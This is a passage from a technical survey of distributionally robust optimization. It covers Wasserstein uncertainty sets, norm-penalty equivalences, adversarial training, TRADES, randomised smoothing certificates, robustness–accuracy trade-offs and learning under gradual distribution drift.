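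The worst-case loss is infinite if the loss grows faster than the cost. Suppose a sensor always reads 0, the loss is the square of the reading, the cost is the distance moved and the radius is 0.1. The adversary can change one reading in 100 to 10, for an average loss of 1, or one in 10,000 to 1,000, for an average loss of 100. Moving fewer readings further in this way raises the average loss without limit. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a similar example to show that the worst-case loss can stay infinite even as the radius shrinks towards zero. A squared loss therefore needs a cost that grows at least as fast as the square of the distance. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$, written $W_p$, averages the $p$-th power of the distance moved and then takes the $p$-th root, so *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) excludes orders below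 2.

### Norm penalties as worst cases

For linear regression, the worst case has a simple formula. The model predicts $\theta\cdot x$, with squared loss and errors $u_i=y_i-\theta\cdot x_i$. The transport cost of moving an input by a vector $\Delta$ is $\|\Delta\|_q^2$, where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is a norm such as the Euclidean one ($q=2$), and the labels stay fixed.

A move of length $s_i=\|\Delta_i\|_q$ changes the prediction by at most $\|\theta\|_p\,s_i$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. This is Hölder's inequality, and a move in the right direction achieves equality. The adversary can therefore increase the size of each error from $|u_i|$ to $|u_i|+\|\theta\|_p\,s_i$. By the triangle inequality,

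$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\big(|u_i|+\|\theta\|_p s_i\big)^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i u_i^2}+\|\theta\|_p\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i s_i^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i u_i^2}+\sqrt r\,\|\theta\|_p.$$

Both inequalities become equalities if he spends the whole budget and moves each example in proportion to its error. The worst-case loss is thus exactly

$$\left(\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i u_i^2}+\sqrt r\,\|\theta\|_p\right)^2.$$

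For $q=\infty$, where the length of a move is the largest change in any coordinate, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the parameters. Minimising this worst case gives the square-root lasso, an established regression method that tends to set many parameters to zero. Blanchet and colleagues point out that the usual penalty coefficient can then be interpreted as the size of the uncertainty set.

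The worst-case loss depends on the choice of norm as well as the radius. Suppose two thermometers measure the same tank. Model A uses only the first, so $\theta=(1,0)$, and model B averages them, so $\theta=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Both have a mean squared error of 0.04, and $\sqrt r=0.1$. With the Euclidean norm, the worst-case loss is 0.09 for A and 0.073 for B, because a move of a given length can change a single reading more than it can change the average of two. With $q=\infty$, the worst-case loss is 0.09 for both, because both thermometers can drift by the full amount at once and averaging does not reduce a drift they share.

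Other regularisers have similar derivations. If the slope of the loss is at most 1 and the cost is the distance itself, the worst case is the average loss plus $r\|\theta\|_p$. This covers absolute error, logistic regression and support vector machines, and Li and colleagues used it to separate outliers from later shift. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared norm, results from also requiring the average of each example's destinations to equal its original position. The moves then have no systematic effect on the error, and the worst case is the mean squared error plus $r\|\theta\|_2^2$.

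For more general losses, Blanchet and colleagues give an approximation for small radii. If the cost is the squared distance, the adversary moves the examples along the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This raises the average loss by about $\sqrt r$ times the gradient's root mean square size. Wasserstein DRO therefore penalises a loss that changes quickly when an input moves, whereas DRO with the χ²-divergence penalises losses that vary between examples.

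However, a norm penalty can correspond to an implausible shift. The logistic loss reaches its full slope only for confidently wrong predictions, so the adversary has to move a tiny fraction of the data extremely far to approach a worst case of $r\|\theta\|_p$ above the average loss. The penalty is a valid bound for every distribution in the set, but it may greatly overstate the damage from a shift that moves many examples a little.

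### Choosing the radius

One way to choose the radius is to make the set large enough to contain the true training distribution $P$ with high probability. The worst-case loss is then an upper bound on the expected loss under $P$, with the same probability. For distributions without heavy tails in $d>2$ dimensions, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive a $W_1$ radius that shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$. Halving the radius takes about $2^d$ times as much data, or roughly 1,000 times in ten dimensions. The rate is slow because a sample leaves large gaps in a high-dimensional space, and some probability mass has to move across them to turn the empirical distribution into $P$. In one dimension, the radius shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$.

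The faster rate is also available in higher dimensions under a weaker requirement on the set. If the practitioner only needs good parameters, it may be enough for the set to contain some distribution with the same best parameters as $P$, even if it excludes $P$ itself. Blanchet and colleagues describe this approach, which allows a budget of order $1/n$ when the transport cost is squared distance. This corresponds to a distance of order $n^{-1/2}$ for any fixed number of dimensions. The protection also adds a bias of order $n^{-1/2}$ to the estimated parameters, the same order as ordinary sampling error.

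Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or the bootstrap, because their formula for it is too conservative. Its constants are larger than necessary, it is not tailored to the particular data, and the worst-case loss can be a valid bound even when $P$ lies outside the set. But cross-validation tests a model on held-out parts of the training data, so if those parts are chosen at random, it selects a radius that works well when the distribution does not change.

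None of these choices protects against a lasting shift. Suppose wear will make a sensor read 0.1 too high next year, and the practitioner uses a radius of $1/\sqrt n$. With 100 readings, the radius is 0.1, and the set just includes the distribution of next year's readings. With 10,000 readings, the radius is 0.01, and the set excludes that distribution, although the sensor's error is the same.

As with the χ²-divergence, protection against a shift requires a fixed radius, which has to be chosen using information from outside the sample. For a sensor, the radius might come from the manufacturer's figure for yearly wear. In a finance example from Blanchet and colleagues, outside information also determines the cost function. An investor choosing a portfolio starts from past returns and looks up the implied volatility for each, a measure of expected price swings derived from option prices. If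 the implied volatility for one return is twice the average, moving that return costs half as much. The adversary can therefore make larger changes to the returns for which traders expect larger price swings.

### A limit on every example

So far, the adversary has had a budget for the average movement. A stricter rule lets every example move by at most ε. The corresponding distance is $W_\infty$, the smallest ε for which some plan turns one distribution into the other without moving any mass further than ε. For this set, the worst-case expected loss equals the average of the worst losses at each point:

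$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,\hat P_n)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\sup_{d(z,z_i)\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;z).$$

The proof takes two steps:

1. Take any $Q$ in the set. Some plan produces it by moving no example further than ε, so the loss at each destination is at most the largest loss within ε of where that example started. Averaging over the examples shows that the left side is at most the right side.
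2. Move each example to the point within ε where its loss is greatest. The result is a distribution in the set, and its expected loss is the right side. The left side is therefore at least as large. If no point attains the greatest loss, points that come arbitrarily close to it give the same conclusion.

*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the same equality for any starting distribution if the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values. When only inputs can move, the right side is the objective of adversarial training, in which the model trains on inputs that an adversary has altered by at most ε. *Adversarial flows* (2024) derives this version by assigning an infinite transport cost to any change of label. Adversarial training is therefore a form of DRO, although it is usually described in terms of individual inputs. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional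 Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) finds no comparably strong connection for φ-divergence sets.

If every example moves by at most ε, the average movement is at most ε as well. The $W_1$ set of the same radius therefore contains the whole $W_\infty$ set, and its worst-case loss is at least as large. It can be much larger, as the classifier with ten examples and the sensor that always reads 0 show:

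| Data and loss | Every example moves at most 0.1 | Examples move 0.1 on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten examples, error rate | 10% | 40% |
| Sensor, square of the reading | 0.01 | unbounded |
| Sensor, amount by which the reading exceeds 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

In the last row, the adversary with an average budget can change one reading in 1,000 to 100, which gives an expected loss of 0.099. He can bring the loss closer to 0.1 by moving a smaller fraction further, but he can never reach it, so there is no single worst distribution. If the practitioner knows that the sensor cannot read more than 5, she can exclude higher readings, and the worst-case loss falls to 0.08.

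In linear regression, an adversary that can move each example by at most $\varepsilon$ increases the size of every error by the same amount, $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_p$. With an average budget, the adversary moves the examples with the largest errors furthest and leaves perfectly predicted ones where they are. Average budgets therefore share a weakness with reweighting, because they emphasise the examples with the largest errors, which may be mislabelled.

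The better rule depends on the expected change. Steady wear shifts every reading by a similar small amount, and a $W_\infty$ set can include this without including rare extreme readings. If the sensor might occasionally fail and return a value that is far off, a $W_\infty$ set would need a radius as large as that error, and would then allow every reading to be that far off. A limit on the average shift can allow for the rare failure with a much smaller radius.

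### Penalised training for neural networks

For neural networks, the dual form is hard to use because each example requires a search for the input where loss minus cost is greatest. That function can have many local peaks. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid the difficulty by fixing the price λ instead of the radius. They minimise the average of

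$$\ell_\lambda(\theta;z_i)=\sup_z\big[\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda c(z,z_i)\big].$$

Suppose the adversary maximises the loss minus a penalty, which is λ times half the squared distance it moves the point, and the gradient of the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If λ is greater than $L$, the penalty curves upwards faster than the loss can, so the objective has a single peak, which simple gradient steps find quickly. For example, let the loss be $x^2/2$, so that $L=1$, and start at $x=1$. The peak is at 1.1 when λ is 11, and at 2 when λ is 2. When λ is 1 or less there is no peak, and the adversary moves the point as far as it can. The method therefore works well only when λ is large and the adversary moves the examples a short way.

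Each training step draws an example, moves it to the peak and updates the network to reduce the loss there. This takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other kinds of adversarial training. The loss must be smooth in the input, which rules out networks built from ReLUs, a common component whose output has a sharp bend. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard, and use a smooth alternative to ReLUs.

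The dual form also provides a certificate. With high probability, for every radius $r$,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]\;\le\;\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_\lambda(\theta;z_i)+\epsilon_n,$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$. The set on the left is centred on the true training distribution $P$, although the practitioner can compute the first two terms on the right from her sample. The bound is tightest when $r$ equals the average transport cost of the moves the adversary made on the training data. But $\epsilon_n$ also grows with the complexity of the network, and Sinha and colleagues concede that the full bound may be too loose for security-critical uses. They leave $\epsilon_n$ out when they plot the certificate. As an alternative, they apply the dual form directly to a set of test examples, which gives a bound without $\epsilon_n$, but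 only for shifts of that test set.

They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The loss minus the penalty had a single peak for 98% of the training images. Every method they compared, including ERM, classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly. The penalised method matched or outperformed other kinds of adversarial training under attacks too small for people to notice, but did worse under large attacks. When the penalty is weak enough to prepare for large attacks, a single peak is no longer guaranteed.

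Later work has relaxed the smoothness requirement. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) studies classifiers that average a network's predictions over random noise added to the input, which smooths out the sharp bends. Large shifts remain difficult. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library with 14 forms of DRO. The library solves the problem exactly for linear and kernel models but only approximately for neural networks and tree-based models. An approximate search may miss the most damaging input and so underestimate the worst-case loss.

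## Small adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that imperceptibly small changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They found these changes by searching for the perturbation that most increased the network's error, and called the altered images adversarial examples. The same altered image often fooled several networks, even ones with different architectures or training data. Early explanations attributed this vulnerability to the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, in which many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output.

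### Limits on the size of a perturbation

Let $x$ be an image with $d$ colour values, each between 0 and 1. The adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$, and a norm limits its size to ε. The two usual choices are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j\delta_j^2}\le\varepsilon.$$

An L∞ limit caps the change to each colour value separately. The standard limit for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, is 8/255, which lets the adversary change all 3,072 colour values in an image by up to 8 levels each on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. An L2 limit caps the combined size of the changes. With a limit of 0.5, the adversary can change one colour value by half its range, or all of them by about two levels each.

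The perturbed image keeps its original label, so ε has to be small enough for that label to remain correct. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an adversary who can change each pixel value by 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier could then do better than guess.

### Worst and typical perturbations of a linear classifier

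Suppose a linear classifier predicts the label $y=\pm1$ from the sign of $w\cdot x+b$. The margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the prediction is correct. Under an L∞ limit, the adversary lowers the margin most by moving every value by the full ε, in the direction that its weight makes harmful:

$$\delta_j=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j),\qquad \text{loss of margin}=\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|.$$

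With 1,000 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the worst perturbation reduces the margin by 0.31. If each input value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel. Each change shifts the margin by 0.00031, so the standard deviation of the total shift is $\sqrt{1000}\times0.00031$, or about 0.01. The worst perturbation therefore causes an error on an example with a margin of 0.2, but a random one would have to reduce the margin by 20 standard deviations to do so.

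When all the weights of a linear classifier have the same size, the worst perturbation changes its output by $\sqrt d$ times the standard deviation of the change caused by random noise of the same size, where $d$ is the number of inputs. This ratio is 32 for 1,000 inputs, 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. It is the same under an L2 limit. A classifier can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail under a perturbation of the same size. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, note a similar pattern in neural networks. Only very strong random noise fools most of them, but in a few directions the decision boundary lies very close to almost any image.

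Many real changes are neither random nor chosen to do harm. If a camera makes every value brighter by 8/255, the margin changes by 8/255 times the sum of the weights, in which positive and negative weights cancel. With 500 weights of each sign, the margin does not change. With 600 of one sign and 400 of the other, it changes by 0.06, a fifth of the worst-case change.

For a neural network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method computes it once and moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss:

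$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta;x,y)\big).$$

On MNIST's handwritten digits, a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, and this attack raised it to 99% with ε = 0.25. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. The main evidence for the linear explanation is that such a crude linear attack works on neural networks.

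Goodfellow and colleagues then trained on these altered images together with the originals, and the error under attack fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more. In logistic regression, training on the worst perturbation subtracts $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$ from the margin before the loss is computed, whereas Wasserstein DRO that limits only the average movement adds the same term to the loss itself. For a confident prediction with a margin of 5, losing 0.31 of margin raises the logistic loss from 0.0067 to 0.0092, while the added penalty is 0.31 at any level of confidence. In practice, adversarial training worked on MNIST with ε = 0.25, but a direct penalty on the first layer's weights with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% error on its own training data.

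### Adversarial training as an algorithm

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimax problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\ell(\theta;x_i+\delta_i,y_i).$$

This is DRO with a limit on how far every example can move. For a neural network, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the algorithm approximates it by projected gradient ascent:

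1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every colour value by a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
3. If a value is now more than ε from the original, put it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
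5. Update the network's parameters by one gradient step that lowers the loss on the altered images.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven steps of 2 levels each and limited the total change to 8 levels from the original value. If a pixel value starts at 100, the random start moves it to 103, and increasing it always raises the loss, then the first two steps move it to 105 and 107. The third moves it to 109, which the projection reduces to 108.

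Step 5 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes when the parameters do. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. To first order, no small permitted change to the worst perturbation can raise the loss, so only the direct effect of the parameters matters. Neither condition holds for the networks that Mądry and colleagues used, but the loss on altered images still fell steadily during training.

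The inner search could also get stuck at a harmless perturbation. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that a network that resists this attack will resist any attack that relies on gradients. Their evidence is empirical, and they acknowledge that isolated, more damaging perturbations may exist.

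Robust classification also requires a larger network. A straight line may separate two sets of points but cut through the squares of half-width ε around them, so the robust boundary has to bend. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against the strong attack, the networks gave every image the same label. Their large CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

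A model's accuracy under attack depends on the strength of the attack. The MNIST network from the same work classified 95.6% of images correctly under the one-step attack and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Training against a weak attack can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained with the fast gradient sign method at 8/255 classified 84.89% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, because it had learned to resist only one-step perturbations. A network trained with a modified one-step method avoided this failure, with an accuracy of 51.31% under a 50-step gradient attack but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

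### TRADES

Adversarial training uses only altered images, which gives the practitioner no direct control over how much ordinary accuracy to give up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is the share of unaltered examples that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of examples that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so the adversary can push them across. If a classifier gets all ten of its examples right but one lies within ε of the boundary, its natural error is 0 and its robust error is 10%.

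Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\beta\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(p_\theta(x_i),\,p_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ denotes the class probabilities the network predicts, and $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, usually by KL divergence. The weight β controls the balance. The inner search works as in adversarial training, but starts slightly away from the original image because $D$ and its gradient are both zero there.

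On CIFAR-10, with a limit of about 8/255 and a medium-sized network, Zhang and colleagues measured the following accuracies:

| Weight β | Unaltered images | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first increases in β make the network much more robust and reduce ordinary accuracy only slightly. Going from 3 to 5 lowers ordinary accuracy by two points and raises accuracy under attack by one. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered ordinary accuracy by a quarter of a point. With a larger network on CIFAR-10 and β = 6, TRADES correctly classified 56.6% of images under attack and 84.9% without, against 47.0% and 87.3% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

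### Randomised smoothing

By 2019 attackers had broken many defences that had seemed to work, including seven from a single 2018 conference. A certificate avoids this problem because it proves that no perturbation within a given radius changes the prediction. Exact methods for checking a network did not scale to large ones. Randomised smoothing gets round this by building a new classifier $g$ from any classifier $f$:

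$$g(x)=\text{the class that } f \text{ most often assigns to } x+\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an image can move before $g$ could change its answer. If $f$ assigns the most likely class with probability at least $p_A$ under the noise, and every other class with probability at most $p_B$, then $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

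$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For σ = 0.5, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.64. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 1.16.

The proof is itself a worst-case argument, this time over classifiers. Take two classes. All we know is that $f$ chooses class A with probability $p_A$ under noise centred on $x$. Now move the centre by δ. The classifier for which this does most damage has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, because that puts the whole region of class B where the noise is moving. For this classifier, the probability of class A falls to

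$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $p_A=0.9$, σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of length 0.5, it is still 61%. Since the flat boundary is possible given what we know, no one can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

The probabilities have to come from many noisy copies of each image, so the certificate holds with a chosen high probability instead of with certainty. Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a radius at least as large as the one stated:

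| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several other studies that find this trade-off in smoothed classifiers, and work that obtains larger radii by combining smoothing with adversarial training.

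A perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.0 can change a single pixel across its whole range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. But spread evenly over all the colour values of a 224-by-224 photograph, it changes each by less than one level. These certificates therefore fall far short of the L∞ limit of 4/255 usual for ImageNet.

### What robustness costs

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinarily trained models. The last column of the table covers only models whose exact architecture has a known accuracy under ordinary training. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

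| Benchmark and L∞ limit | Best accuracy under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

The averages include old models, and the gap has narrowed. The best robust CIFAR-10 model in the table classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, more than many earlier robust models but still 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. In two cases, a robust model was slightly more accurate than an ordinary model with the same or a closely related architecture. These comparisons use published accuracies, so differences in training recipes and extra data also affect the gaps.

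The best possible accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 may be well below 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) extrapolated from models of different sizes and predicted that this accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on attacked images, because about a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original label. A perturbation limit of 8/255 can therefore be too large for some images.

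Robust models also need more data. The two leading models of 2023, with accuracies of 71.07% and 70.69% under attack, each used an additional 50 million synthetic images, according to leaderboard entries in *Initial Query*, a page on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. One reason is that a robust classifier has to be right in a whole region around each image. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, estimate that placing the decision boundary to within ε everywhere in d dimensions takes roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^d$ examples. For ε = 0.1, that is about 230 in two dimensions and 23 billion in ten. About $1/\varepsilon^{3d}$ examples are enough for their finite-sample guarantee, but far fewer may do in practice because real images fill only a small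 part of the space of possible pixel values.

Some of the extra data can be unlabelled, because the second term of TRADES compares two predictions and does not use the label. In the robust self-training described in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), a model from ordinary training labels the extra images. A second model then learns to match those labels and to keep its predictions stable under attack. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists robust self-training among the methods that improve the balance between accuracy and robustness.

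The extra computation in adversarial training comes from the inner search. With seven ascent steps, each parameter update takes eight gradient computations instead of one. Zhang and colleagues put the typical slowdown at more than tenfold, though they also cite faster algorithms.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robustness and ordinary accuracy can conflict even in a simple setting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the mechanism: a classifier can predict the label very well by averaging many features that are each only weakly related to it, but a robust classifier has to ignore those features.

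For example, let the label be +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Another 10,000 weak features each equal 0.03 times the label plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But an adversary who can move every feature by 0.06 can shift that average from +0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse, and its sign is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The adversary cannot change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

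No other classifier, however flexible, can combine the two advantages. To exceed 95% accuracy on unaltered data, it has to follow the weak features in some cases where they contradict the strong one. But after an attack, the weak features are reversed and the strong one is still correct in most examples. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues attribute the trade-off in real networks to such features, which predict the label well but change under small perturbations.

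Zhang and colleagues constructed a more extreme example. Inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the label alternates in stripes of width ε. The correct classifier never errs on unaltered inputs, but the adversary can push every input into a neighbouring stripe, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% with or without the adversary. The adversary can move an input to where its original label is wrong, and the robust objective still counts any other label as an error.

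Others doubt that robustness must reduce accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes the trade-off as inherent but also cites theoretical work that disputes this. Preetum Nakkiran found a problem on which every linear classifier faces a severe trade-off, and attributed it to the simplicity of the classifiers rather than to robustness itself. Morris and colleagues support this view with a theorem about two-class problems. If a classifier can take any shape, the decision boundary that is best under attack lies within a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the one that is best without attack, or within a constant times ε if the boundary without attack is smooth. The boundary moves because the adversary can push nearby data across it, so the robust boundary rounds off corners. An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ in d dimensions. For ε = 0.01 in ten dimensions,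 that is 0.68, compared with 0.1 for $\sqrt\varepsilon$, ignoring constants.

These results are compatible. The examples with weak features and stripes use a distribution for which the given ε is large. Morris and colleagues fix the distribution and study what happens as ε shrinks, and their constants depend on how clearly the more likely class changes at the boundary. Whether a trade-off is unavoidable for a task therefore depends on how ε compares with the differences between the classes. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, some attacked images no longer fit their labels, which indicates that part of the robust error is unavoidable. But larger networks, more data and better training could still narrow the gap between 75% and about 90%. On easy tasks, adversarial training may not increase the ordinary error. In Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiments, it lowered that error from 0.94% to 0.84%.

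### Why researchers adopted norm limits

Norm limits became standard partly because they are precise. Mądry and colleagues wanted to state which attacks a model should resist before designing the defence, instead of patching the model against one known attack after another. Once the norm and ε are fixed, anyone can attack a published model under the same rules, and a single permitted perturbation that changes a correct prediction proves the model vulnerable. For images, ε also has a natural minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues note that an ordinary digital image discards differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not respond to them.

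Norm limits also suit an attacker who has to keep the change hidden. For example, someone trying to get a forbidden image past a filter needs to change the model's output without visibly changing the image. But norm limits describe only some attackers, because a slight rotation can leave an image looking the same while changing many pixels by large amounts.

### Weather, fashion and new equipment

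Most distribution shift involves no attacker. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, argue that changes in lighting, weather or background can greatly reduce a network's accuracy, and that small additive perturbations cannot represent them. Snow covers whole parts of a scene, and a change in fashion replaces the clothes people wear in photographs. Even a new camera that makes every image brighter by 10% of the full range changes each pixel value by about 25 levels, well outside a limit of 8. Raising the limit enough to include the brighter images would also let the adversary change every pixel independently by up to that amount. Training would then have to cover a huge number of noise patterns that no camera produces.

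Robey and colleagues keep the minimax problem but replace the norm limit with a model of natural variation. This is a function $G(x,\delta)$ that takes an image and returns the same scene under different conditions, such as heavier snow, with δ specifying the conditions. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell(\theta;G(x,\delta),y)\Big].$$

The adversary can choose how much snow falls but cannot edit individual pixels. For rotation or scaling, $G$ is a known formula. For weather, $G$ is a generative network trained on unlabelled images taken under both conditions. If $G(x,\delta)=x+\delta$, the method reduces to adversarial training.

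This raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points over other methods on parts of ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with simulated snow, frost, altered contrast and similar changes. The method also beat adversarial training with norm limits on several collections of traffic signs and house numbers. A model of variation learned on one data set worked on others, and Robey and colleagues combined two models to prepare for two changes at once. But the changes in ImageNet-C are synthetic, and the method helps only with the kinds of variation that $G$ can produce. Someone has to foresee the change and find images of it, which is easy for snow but impossible for a scanner that has not been built yet. $G$ also cannot represent concept shift, because it leaves the label unchanged.

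A norm limit can still be useful for changes that are not attacks, because worst-case accuracy is a lower bound on the accuracy after any change within the limit, whatever causes it. The actual accuracy may be much higher, as it is for the linear classifier under a uniform change of brightness. The bound also requires a certificate, because accuracy under AutoAttack may overstate the true worst-case accuracy. For the smoothed ImageNet classifier, the 49% is a lower bound, up to sampling error, for changes with an L2 norm below 0.5. The camera that brightens every image by 10% of the range changes a 224-by-224 photograph by an L2 norm of about 39, so the certificate gives no guarantee for that change, even if the classifier still recognises the brighter photographs.

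## How gradual drift differs from a worst-case shift

An uncertainty set describes a single change, from a reference distribution to any distribution within the radius. Gradual drift is a series of changes, with data observed after each one. The practitioner can discard old data, update the model as new data arrive, or extrapolate the trend, but the minimax problem includes none of these options.

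### How much old data to use

The usual model of drift is a sequence of distributions $P_1,\dots,P_T$, one for each period, in which consecutive distributions differ by at most Δ. Peter Bartlett introduced this limit in 1992, according to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023). The difference can be the total variation distance or the discrepancy, which is the largest gap in expected loss that any candidate model has between the two distributions. Each period supplies one example, and the practitioner wants a model for the current distribution $P_T$. One example from $P_T$ is too few, so she trains on the last $r$ examples.

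Her model then has two sources of error:

1. The sampling error comes from having only $r$ examples, and is of order $1/\sqrt r$.
2. The drift error comes from using old examples. By the triangle inequality, a distribution that is $t$ periods old differs from $P_T$ by at most $t\Delta$, so the average over the window differs from it by less than $r\Delta$.

Leaving out constants, the total is at most $1/\sqrt r + r\Delta$. Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives

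$$r=(2\Delta)^{-2/3},\qquad \text{error}=\tfrac32(2\Delta)^{1/3}\approx1.9\,\Delta^{1/3}.$$

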